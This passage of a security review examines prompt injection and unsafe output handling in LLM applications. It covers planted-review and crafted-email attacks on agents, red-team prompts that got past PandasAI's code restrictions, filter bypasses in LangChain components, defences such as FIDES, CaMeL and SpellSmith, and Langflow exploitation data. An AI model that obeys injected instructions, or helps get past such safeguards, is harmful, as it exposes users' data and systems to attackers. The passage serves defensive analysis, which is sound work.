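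With the rules in place, no direct attack worked on any model. Against the planted review, the rules made almost no difference overall, because they stopped the attack on GPT-oss while Llama went from complying six times to complying every time. The rules alone don't explain Llama's increase, because the researchers also added a notice to the planted review for the second round, claiming that the administrative page was now on the permitted list. A real attacker who guessed that such a list existed could do the same. The researchers didn't try to optimize their direct attacks, so the failure of those attacks is weaker evidence about a determined attacker.

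GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied in ten trials, but this doesn't show that outsiders can't steer a model's output. Even in independent trials, no successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. These trials weren't independent, because the researchers ran all ten in one conversation, where the model could read its earlier refusals before each new attempt. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to nearly a single word. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Nasr and colleagues that bypassed more than a dozen defences of the kind that only lower the odds of an attack.

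Treating model output as untrusted can be justified even if the model has never failed a test, because it is enough that the developer can't rule out an attacker steering the model. A developer who depends on one model's refusals also has to test again whenever the provider replaces that model.

In TicketOracle the danger remains in the tool, which will fetch any address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply an event identifier, which the application checks before building the address. They also recommend requiring a login for the administrative interface and adding network rules that block requests from the server to itself. They didn't measure these changes, but using an event identifier would prevent the model from choosing the address.

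### A warning in the tool's description

Advice to fix the tool is little use to a company that connects its agent to an MCP server written by strangers, since the company has to wait for them to repair the server. Shi and colleagues found that, on average, a repair took 37.3 days and changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files. Flaws without a patch had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Of 41 flaws that developers had tried to fix, four were still exploitable.

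Their alternative, SpellSmith, leaves the server alone and changes what the model reads about it. Every MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, and only 7% of the 1,856 descriptions the researchers collected included any security guidance. SpellSmith works in three steps:

1. It uses the tool's name, description and argument list to estimate which sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments an outsider might influence and which weaknesses could follow.
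2. It adds this to the description, with a policy on which requests the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments. The model can then refuse the call or revise it.

In the test, GPT-4o received 792 malicious prompts that targeted real flaws in 45 servers. The table gives the share that succeeded at least once.

| Tool description | Without the reconsidering step | With it |
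|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| With a general warning about this family of flaws | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| With a warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| With the risk SpellSmith identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The last figure is one prompt out of 792, down from 506. Reconsidering alone, without changes to the descriptions, reduced the number to 25.

A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than an accurate general warning, and nearly as well as a warning about the right flaw. This suggests that a specific-sounding warning makes GPT-4o more cautious overall, whether or not it describes the actual danger. Extra caution makes the model less useful if it also refuses ordinary requests, but the reported tests don't include any, so an assistant that refused every call would score 0% in this table.

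The results also cover only one model, which was already old by 2026. The paper's introduction claims tests against attackers who adapt to the defence and a comparison with fixes in code, but the results include neither. TicketOracle's planted review shows why the missing tests matter, because an attacker who knows the warning's wording can write a message that claims to override it.

SpellSmith is still worth using while a server remains unpatched, because it lowers the chance that a model sends a harmful argument by mistake or through manipulation. It can't protect a server that also accepts calls from other clients, since those clients may never receive the new descriptions.

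### What a keyword filter gets wrong

The next place to check is the model's output, before anything acts on it. Ma and colleagues incidentally collected evidence on such checks when they asked coding agents to repair the 116 vulnerabilities in their LiLCVE dataset.

The evaluation covered 20 configurations, pairing each of five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). A repair counted only if the program built, the known attack and several variants failed, and normal functions still worked. Two of the tools handle only Python, so they attempted fewer cases.

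Averaged over the 20 configurations, the tools repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the LLM-ecosystem ones. One passage of the paper's text swaps these two groups, but its table of results is clear. The best configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop cases. Adding up all the attempts in the table gives very different rates for different sinks:

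| What happens to the model's output | Attempts | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as code or an expression | 400 | 135 (34%) |
| It runs as a database query | 132 | 16 (12%) |
| It selects a tool or fills in its arguments | 116 | 12 (10%) |
| It appears in an interface as HTML or Markdown | 64 | 5 (8%) |
| A parser or dispatcher processes it | 60 | 33 (55%) |

Ma and colleagues suggest that calls to eval are easy to find in the code, and that it is easy to see where the repair should go. A query has to remain useful after the repair, so the tool has to work out which queries the application needs. The parser row is based on only three vulnerabilities.

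The researchers also asked whether the model's involvement itself made a flaw harder to fix. The odds of successfully repairing a flaw that involved the model were 58% of those for LLM-ecosystem flaws, an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.578. Adjusting for the repair tool, programming language, severity score or year, one at a time, gave ratios between 0.557 and 0.595. All the confidence intervals stayed below 1, though some only just.

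When the researchers adjusted for all their variables together, the ratio rose to 0.776, and they give no interval. Some of the difference therefore comes from the kinds of software involved, and the rest might be chance. The correct fixes were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14, and the regression did not adjust for size.

Of 571 failed repair attempts, 469 produced a patch, and 339 of those patches (72.3%) passed either the functional tests or the security tests but not both. Of these, 219 kept the program working but left it open to at least one attack, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke legitimate functionality.

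The repair of LlamaIndex's JSONalyze (CVE-2024-12911), where a model-written query could create files through SQLite's ATTACH command, broke something legitimate. The repair tool searched each query for dangerous keywords. Suppose a support database has a column called attach, which records whether a ticket has an attachment:

```sql
SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE attach = 1;
```

A filter that blocks the word "attach" also rejects a query that only reads a column with that name. LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authorizer instead. SQLite reports reading that column to the authorizer as a read, and opening another database file as an attach, however the query is written.

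The chat interface ChuanhuChatGPT displayed model-written HTML without sanitizing it, so a script in a reply could run in a user's browser (CVE-2024-3402). A repair tool escaped the HTML in the function that normally prepares messages. This stopped three variants of the attack, but a message already wrapped in the interface's own markup skipped that part of the function and reached the browser unchanged. The developers fixed the flaw by turning sanitization back on in the component that displays messages, which every message has to pass through.

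A filter can therefore fail by misreading a text or by never receiving it, and moving the check to the sink addresses both problems. The experiment provides less evidence about prompts because its tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, so a patch that only improved the prompt would have failed automatically.

In large languages such as SQL, Python and HTML, many texts can have the same effect, but developers can avoid this problem when only a few replies are acceptable. If the model must return one of three column names, comparing its reply with the list catches everything else. Checking the output is then as reliable as checking at the interpreter, and simpler. A validator that parses whole queries is more reliable than a text filter but less reliable than a fixed list, because its parser may differ from the database's.

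### OWASP's advice, sink by sink

OWASP's seven recommendations for improper output handling don't distinguish between these layers. The table shows how each one applies to the four kinds of sink. "As written" means a developer can benefit from following the recommendation literally.

| Recommendation | Query engine | Deserializer | File system | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as any other user and validate its output | Adapt: visitors don't write whole statements, so limit the database account too | As written: check the fields against a fixed schema | As written, if the check uses the resolved path | Adapt: visitors don't submit programs, so isolate the code |
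| Follow OWASP's verification standard | As written | As written | As written | As written |
| Encode output shown to users | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Match the encoding to the destination | Adapt: works for values, but parameters are safer | Adapt: escape the loader's reserved keys | Does not apply | Adapt: give a reply to a template as a value |
| Use parameterized queries | As written for values; no help with names or whole statements | Adapt: protects only the query that fetches the saved data | Does not apply | Adapt: keep the model's value in a variable, outside the program's text |
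| Set a Content Security Policy | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Log and monitor output | As written, after the fact | As written, after the fact | As written, after the fact | As written, after the fact |

Encoding output for users and setting a Content Security Policy protect browsers, so they don't help with the cases in this table. The advice to match the encoding to the destination applies most clearly to serialization, which OWASP doesn't mention. LangChain's serialization flaw was a failure to escape one reserved key.

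The recommendation to use parameterized queries is the easiest to follow without gaining any protection. A developer can meet it as worded by passing a complete model-written statement to a prepared-statement function, and that statement can still delete data.

None of the seven recommendations mentions file paths or deserialization, although OWASP's examples include file paths. A developer using only the list would have to work out independently that a path check should follow links, a loader should accept only named types, and generated code needs isolation. The verification standard fills some of these gaps, but it's a separate document, and the recommendation to follow it covers only validation and sanitization.

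### What the interpreter cannot know

The interpreter determines what a text does, but it often lacks the information to determine whether anyone wanted that done. In Pedro and colleagues' email attack, nothing in the update showed that a planted job posting had prompted it. Likewise, when the shop's refund function receives a real order number, the number doesn't show whether anyone wanted the refund.

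The database engine can check the rules a developer gives it, such as which rows belong to customer 42, but not a rule that depends on the conversation. A read-only role avoids the problem by refusing all updates, which works for a chatbot that only answers questions but not for an agent that needs to change email addresses.

Python's eval is a harder case because it has no reliable equivalent of SQLite's authorizer. Checking at the interpreter therefore means replacing eval with a smaller interpreter, such as the calculator that accepts four operations, or running the code in a sandbox.

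Some harm never reaches an interpreter in a recognizable form, such as when a planted record made the job board's chatbot report that there were no jobs. Only the earlier layers can check for this kind of harm, even though they are unreliable.

Earlier layers also help when nobody is attacking. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to write only read queries is easy to add and prevents many queries that the database would otherwise reject, so the user gets an answer instead of an error message. Adding a read-only database role preserves this benefit, but the prompt instruction doesn't replace the role.

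### Tracking where the data came from

If the interpreter has no record of where data came from, the application can record the origin earlier and pass it along with the data. Several research designs do this with information-flow control, an older technique that labels data and limits what labelled data may do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for agents, describes their goal as preventing untrusted data from having unauthorized influence over privileged tool calls, memory updates and other actions that change state.

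FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

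1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES labels their contents as untrusted, stores them in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the variable contains a meeting request. The second model may answer only yes or no.
3. The main model reads that one answer and decides what to do next.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
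5. The main model requests the calendar event and passes the second variable's name. Before the call runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

An email that tells the agent to forward the mailbox to a stranger can influence the yes-or-no answer, but the main model never reads that instruction. Even a yes derived from an untrusted email makes the context untrusted, so the strictest policy would block the calendar event. Costa and colleagues propose relaxing the policy for such answers because one yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

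The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers reviewed and excluded. The types of cases they excluded include attacks that changed the wording of a reply without affecting the agent's actions or leaking anything, so a misleading summary is still possible.

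The cost appears in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Compared with an agent that has no protection, its completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower. Some of that gap came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The rest came from FIDES working as designed, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions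 in it, as an indirect prompt injection does.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss for such designs at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argue that the comparison is unfair because agents in real products already ask a person before taking risky actions. They therefore propose counting these approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Label checks alone reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

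The researchers' own design, Prudentia, tells the main model about the policies so that it can take them into account when planning. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions, but has to notice if one of the ten is an attacker's. The researchers assume that a person would catch and stop an injected action, but acknowledge that people who see many such prompts start approving them without reading.

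CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter than FIDES. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main model's plan in CaMeL can't depend on anything the tools return, while FIDES lets the model look inside a variable but then removes its access to some actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python and says CaMeL checks each tool call according to where its data came from. Python's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where data in such a program can go.

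Even a perfect record of where data came from would not replace the check at the sink. FIDES's basic policy requires the decision to call a tool to be trusted but lets the arguments come from untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the support agent to open the file named in a customer's email. The policy allows the call because the decision to open a file comes from the user, even though the name comes from the email. If the name leads outside the permitted folder, the file tool has to reject it. A stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would then block the request whenever the file name came from a customer.

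These designs also assume an honest user, so they do not cover direct prompt injection. If customer 42 asks for customer 43's orders, every label is "trusted", and only row-level security or a similar check stops the query. The designs let the model's own mistakes through in the same way.

Labels can also be too coarse, which leads to taint explosion, or too short-lived. *PACE* (2026) makes them finer by recording a separate origin for each argument of a tool call, so one untrusted argument needn't make the others untrusted.

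*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. An instruction that an agent copies from a web page into its notes could then return in a later run as the agent's own memory, with no record of its source. MemLineage therefore stores the label with each memory entry. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) gives any location the agent writes to the combined labels of everything the agent had read.

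It is uncertain how much such gaps matter in practice. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES scored 0.522 out of 1 at detecting whether untrusted content had reached a sink, and the researchers' own system, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928. The researchers also built the 400-scenario test, and NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, whereas FIDES has to decide before each call. Auditing after a run can show a developer which sink needs a check, but it can't stop an unsafe query from running.

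## Flaw or feature: who is responsible, and what has been attacked

People who agree that model-written code needs a sandbox may still disagree about who should set it up. It could be the framework maintainers who wrote the component that runs the code, the application developers who connected it to their data, or the operator who installed the application on a server. Maintainers often say that running the code is the component's purpose, that they have documented the danger, and that whoever deploys the component has to isolate it. Security researchers often answer that a component is vulnerable if it is dangerous as shipped. The outcome of this dispute affects whether the component gets a CVE number and whether anyone releases a fix.

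### What only the deployer knows

LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way the permissions allow, including deleting data if its database account can. The policy recommends combining read-only credentials, a single permitted directory for file access, and containers, because no single measure is perfect. LangChain says that Deep Agents, its ready-made agent package, follows a "trust the LLM" model. The agent can do anything its tools allow, and developers set the limits in the tools or the sandbox.

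Researchers who want checks at the point of effect would agree with most of this, but they disagree about who should add the checks. The maintainers' best argument is that they lack the information to do it. LangChain's developers can't know whether a spreadsheet holds rainfall figures or patients' records, or whether the people asking questions are three analysts or the public. They can't create a read-only account in someone else's database. A sandbox strict enough for a public chatbot might stop an analyst's code from reaching files it needs. An ordinary database driver also runs any DELETE statement it receives, and nobody reports that as a flaw in the driver.

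NVIDIA takes a similar position on coding agents, which it describes as running arbitrary code "by design". In its sandboxing guidance, it treats manipulated model output as the user's responsibility.

### A CVE that the supplier disputes

NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection in LangChain's GmailToolkit, a set of tools that lets an agent use a Gmail account. According to the record, an attacker could run code by sending a crafted email. LangChain objects that the code execution came from user-written code that did not follow LangChain's security practices. The record is therefore labelled "Disputed", and still was in June 2026. Disputed records stay in the databases with a note, while the CVE program withdraws records it rejects.

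If LangChain is right, listing the flaw in security databases does some harm. In *Security Vulnerability*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user who saw it listed as severe asks when a fixed version will come out. On LangChain's view, there is nothing in the library to fix, and the user's application might not contain the code that caused the problem.

However, the post quotes a different account of the harm, in which the planted email makes the agent forward the victim's mail or send messages in their name. An agent can do that with the toolkit's ordinary mail functions, so LangChain's objection about user-written code doesn't apply. The developer still chose to let an agent that reads strangers' email also send email without approval, which OWASP would call excessive agency.

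### Dangerous as shipped

PandasAI is a Python library that lets people ask questions about their data in plain language. A model translates each question into Python or SQL, which PandasAI runs. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's red team used prompts to get past the library's restrictions, which included a ban on importing certain modules, jailbreak protections, and allowlists. Anyone who could type into the chat could then run code with PandasAI's permissions (CVE-2024-12366).

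Unlike the Gmail flaw, this one is not disputed. SinaptikAI, the company behind PandasAI, responded by adding a security setting and releasing a sandbox. The center lists version 2.4.3 and everything earlier as affected, while CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366 (GCVE-0-2024-12366)* lists only 2.4.0, so the wider range is safer to use.

The PandasAI case supports the researchers in two ways. First, someone who installs a coding agent expects it to run code, but someone who asks PandasAI for average sales by region wants a number and may not know that a program ran to produce it. CIRCL's record similarly contrasts the code execution with the explanation the user was supposed to get. Vanna's users were in a similar position, since it ran model-written chart code by default. Second, PandasAI's restrictions gave developers a reason to think the generated code was under control, and warning them about a missing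 sandbox in the documentation doesn't excuse a filter that fails.

The researchers' other strong argument is that a maintainer can change an unsafe default once, but if it stays, every deployer has to discover the danger separately, and some won't. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, most software for running agents now includes some kind of sandbox, but users often have to switch it on, as with Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. SinaptikAI's remedy has the same weakness, because the sandbox is a separate addition and one of the three security levels users can choose turns the protections off.

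Each side is right about some components. If a component's name and documentation make clear that it runs code, and it does nothing until a developer enables it, the maintainers' view seems fair. If the code runs as a hidden step in answering a question, the researchers have the better case. A restriction that attackers can bypass is a flaw on either view, because the maintainer supplied it and the developer relied on it.

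### LangChain's experimental package

LangChain's practice has changed more than its arguments suggest. On July 21, 2023, *remove CVEs (#8092)* by its co-founder Chase (2023) copied the code that had been assigned CVE numbers into an experimental module. That code included PALChain, which has a model write Python to solve a problem, and SQLDatabaseChain, which has a model write SQL and then runs it. Chase wrote that the change involved "Zero changes to functionality".

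Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced a separate package, langchain_experimental, for everything that had raised a CVE. It described the risk as output that is unsafe to pass downstream because of a mistake or prompt injection.

The move helped developers who didn't need these components, because they no longer installed them with the main library. Developers who did need them could follow the migration instructions, change a line or two, and have the same component with the same danger, though its new name served as a warning. LangChain also moved only part of the load_prompt function, its ability to load Python files, and kept the function's other file handling, where researchers later found the path traversal flaw CVE-2026-34070.

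PALChain was still vulnerable in the new package. LangChain had tried to restrict the Python that PALChain would run, but OSV's *PYSEC-2023-194* (2023) records a way around that restriction in October 2023. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* records that the next fix could also be bypassed, using Python attributes that the filter didn't forbid. LangChain closed that gap in version 0.0.52. By repairing the filter, LangChain accepted some responsibility for code it had labeled experimental.

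Under its 2024 bug bounty rules, LangChain paid nothing for reports about its experimental package, which it would mark as "interesting or waste of time", and it also excluded tools. Huntr, which handled the reports, marked one from July 2024 about reading and writing files through LangChain's SQL agent as "informative" rather than as a confirmed vulnerability. Another report from about the same time, on prompt injection in the component that writes Cypher queries, became CVE-2024-8309. The two reports may have differed in ways their titles don't show, but both concerned a component that runs model-written queries. LangChain's current policy, *Responsible Disclosure*, excludes issues that affect only LangChain's users unless LangChain controls the vulnerability.

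### A flag that someone else switches on

LangChain's opt-in flags should appeal to researchers who object to unsafe defaults. Its agent for answering questions about pandas tables has an allow_dangerous_code setting, which is off by default. LangChain warns in the source code that the agent needs a specially sandboxed environment and that developers should not use it with untrusted input. A similar flag, allow_dangerous_requests, covers certain components that send web requests or run model-written graph queries.

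Turning on allow_dangerous_code doesn't isolate the generated code, which runs with the same rights it would have had without the flag. The flag requires a developer to make a decision, which helps only if that developer knows where the agent will run and who will use it.

In Langflow, a program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, that developer didn't know. One block, the CSV Agent, uses LangChain's agent to answer questions about a spreadsheet. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026), Langflow's developers had hardcoded allow_dangerous_code to true, with no option to turn it off. A user of the chat could get the model to call a Python tool that would run operating-system commands on the server (CVE-2026-27966). The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

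| Who | What they control | What happened with the CSV Agent |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's maintainers | The default, and the warning | They left the flag off and asked for a sandbox |
| Langflow's developers | How the block calls LangChain | They turned the flag on for every user |
| The server's operator | The version, the network and the server's permissions | They had no setting for the flag, but could avoid the block or isolate the server |
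| The person in the chat | The text of the question | They could steer the model toward running code |

LangChain's warning was in documentation that a Langflow operator had no reason to read. Langflow's developers consented on behalf of users who didn't know their consent was needed. Even by LangChain's standard, the flaw was Langflow's, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* lists it against Langflow, with a fix in version 1.8.0. The OSV advisory suggested a switch in Langflow's interface, off by default, which would have let the person building the agent choose.

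Updating LangChain would not have helped these operators, because LangChain's code was working as intended. Even when the flaw is in the framework, an application may stay exposed after the maintainers fix it. The application's developers may have pinned an old version or kept a copy of the old code. Some fixes also have to be turned on, as with PandasAI's settings and LangGraph's strict mode for loading checkpoints. If the application's own code causes the problem, as LangChain says of the Gmail flaw, no framework release will remove it, and the operator has to install a fix from the application's developers.

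That last step can take months. CSA's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), an alert from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, warned on May 29 that attackers were using a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed the previous December. The flaw, CVE-2025-34291, let an outsider run code because Langflow failed to check where a request came from.

### Attacks on Langflow

The clearest evidence of what attackers do with LLM software comes from Langflow. Its maintainers published an advisory on CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the security company then set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable servers for observing attackers. The first attack came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how attackers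 could inject code.

The flaw combined two of Langflow's features. Blocks in a flow can contain Python, and visitors can start a public flow without logging in. The web address for starting a flow also accepted a flow definition from the visitor, so a stranger could send their own Python and the server would run it. The attack worked without a model, so the flaw is an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability under the LLM-in-the-loop test.

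Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four of them sent the same code, and Sysdig thinks they probably had a single operator. Later attackers listed files, tried to install further software, and copied the server's environment variables. The machines Sysdig observed were its own decoys, although its headline states that attackers compromised Langflow pipelines. The decoys are evidence of real attacks and of what the attackers wanted, but not of how many companies lost data. Sysdig puts the median time for organizations to install a patch at about 20 days.

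CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on March 25. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a study by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, gives that date and lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have used. Only one had any evidence of exploitation before 2026, and six were on CISA's list.

VulnCheck also runs vulnerable servers as decoys, and Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the flaws. One attacker spent about two weeks on a decoy, installing a program to collect credentials and a tool for remote access. Another mined cryptocurrency, switched off the server's audit log, and used the machine to look for more targets.

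The first attacker got in through CVE-2026-5027. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* explains that Langflow didn't sanitize the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the server. This path traversal doesn't involve a model, because the attacker supplies the file name directly.

In early September 2026, SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768. Langflow has a function that validates the code developers write for their own blocks. An outsider could send text to that function without logging in, and the server would run it as Python with full administrator rights. This attack doesn't need a model either. VulnCheck had seen over 360 attempts on its decoys in the UK, mostly from Russia. The attackers were looking for secret keys and environment variables.

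Researchers reported CVE-2026-0768 in July 2025, and it became public in January 2026 as a zero-day, a flaw disclosed before a fix exists. SecurityWeek gives 1.4.2 as the last affected version, but later versions may also be vulnerable. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that Langflow's developers tightened the validation on September 1, in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, but did not confirm that they had closed this flaw. Version 1.12.0 also has an optional sandbox for code. Holm Security advises operators to update, keep Langflow off the public internet, and replace every key that an exposed server held, since an update doesn't cancel keys that an attacker has already copied.

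### Demonstrations and incidents

In all four of the Langflow flaws whose attacks are described in any detail, the attacker sent a web request straight to the server. Reiter and colleagues describe the other flaws on their list only by type, such as missing authentication or code injection, which doesn't by itself rule out attacks that go through a model. But their list doesn't include CVE-2026-27966, the CSV Agent flaw that does require a model to act. The records differ sharply between flaws that require the model to act and those that don't.

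| Vulnerability | How the attack arrives | Must the model act? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017, Langflow | Web request containing a flow | No | Attacks on decoys; on CISA's list |
| CVE-2026-0768, Langflow | Text sent to the code validator | No | Attacks on decoys |
| CVE-2026-5027, Langflow | File name in an upload | No | Attackers took control of decoys |
| CVE-2026-27966, Langflow | Chat message | Yes | Demonstration only, as of February 2026 |
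| CVE-2025-46059, LangChain (disputed) | Email | Yes | Demonstration only, as of July 2025 |
| CVE-2024-12366, PandasAI | Chat message | Yes | No exploitation recorded by CISA |

GCVE (2026) and GCVE (2025) reproduce CISA's ratings for the two flaws marked as demonstrations. CISA made each rating on the day the record appeared, so attackers may have exploited either flaw since then.

None of these records confirms a real attack in which a model's output carried an outsider's command to a database, object loader, file system or evaluator. The known successes are researchers' work. Microsoft's team opened the Calculator through Semantic Kernel's hotel search, and JFrog's team listed the files in a folder through Vanna, each on its own installation. Liu and colleagues came closer to real conditions by running code on 16 applications that belonged to other people, but they were testing for flaws,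 not stealing data.

Attackers may have had easier options. Someone who can send Python to a Langflow server has no reason to spend several attempts persuading a model to write it, and a direct request gives the same result every time.

The record is also likely to miss attacks that did use the model. Sysdig and VulnCheck put vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet and watched who attacked them, which works better for detecting mass scanning than for detecting an email written for one company's assistant. CISA's list, like other vulnerability databases, rarely covers private chatbots. Victims may not notice an attack either, because if a planted message leads an email agent to forward a customer's file, the log shows the agent sending an email, which it does routinely.
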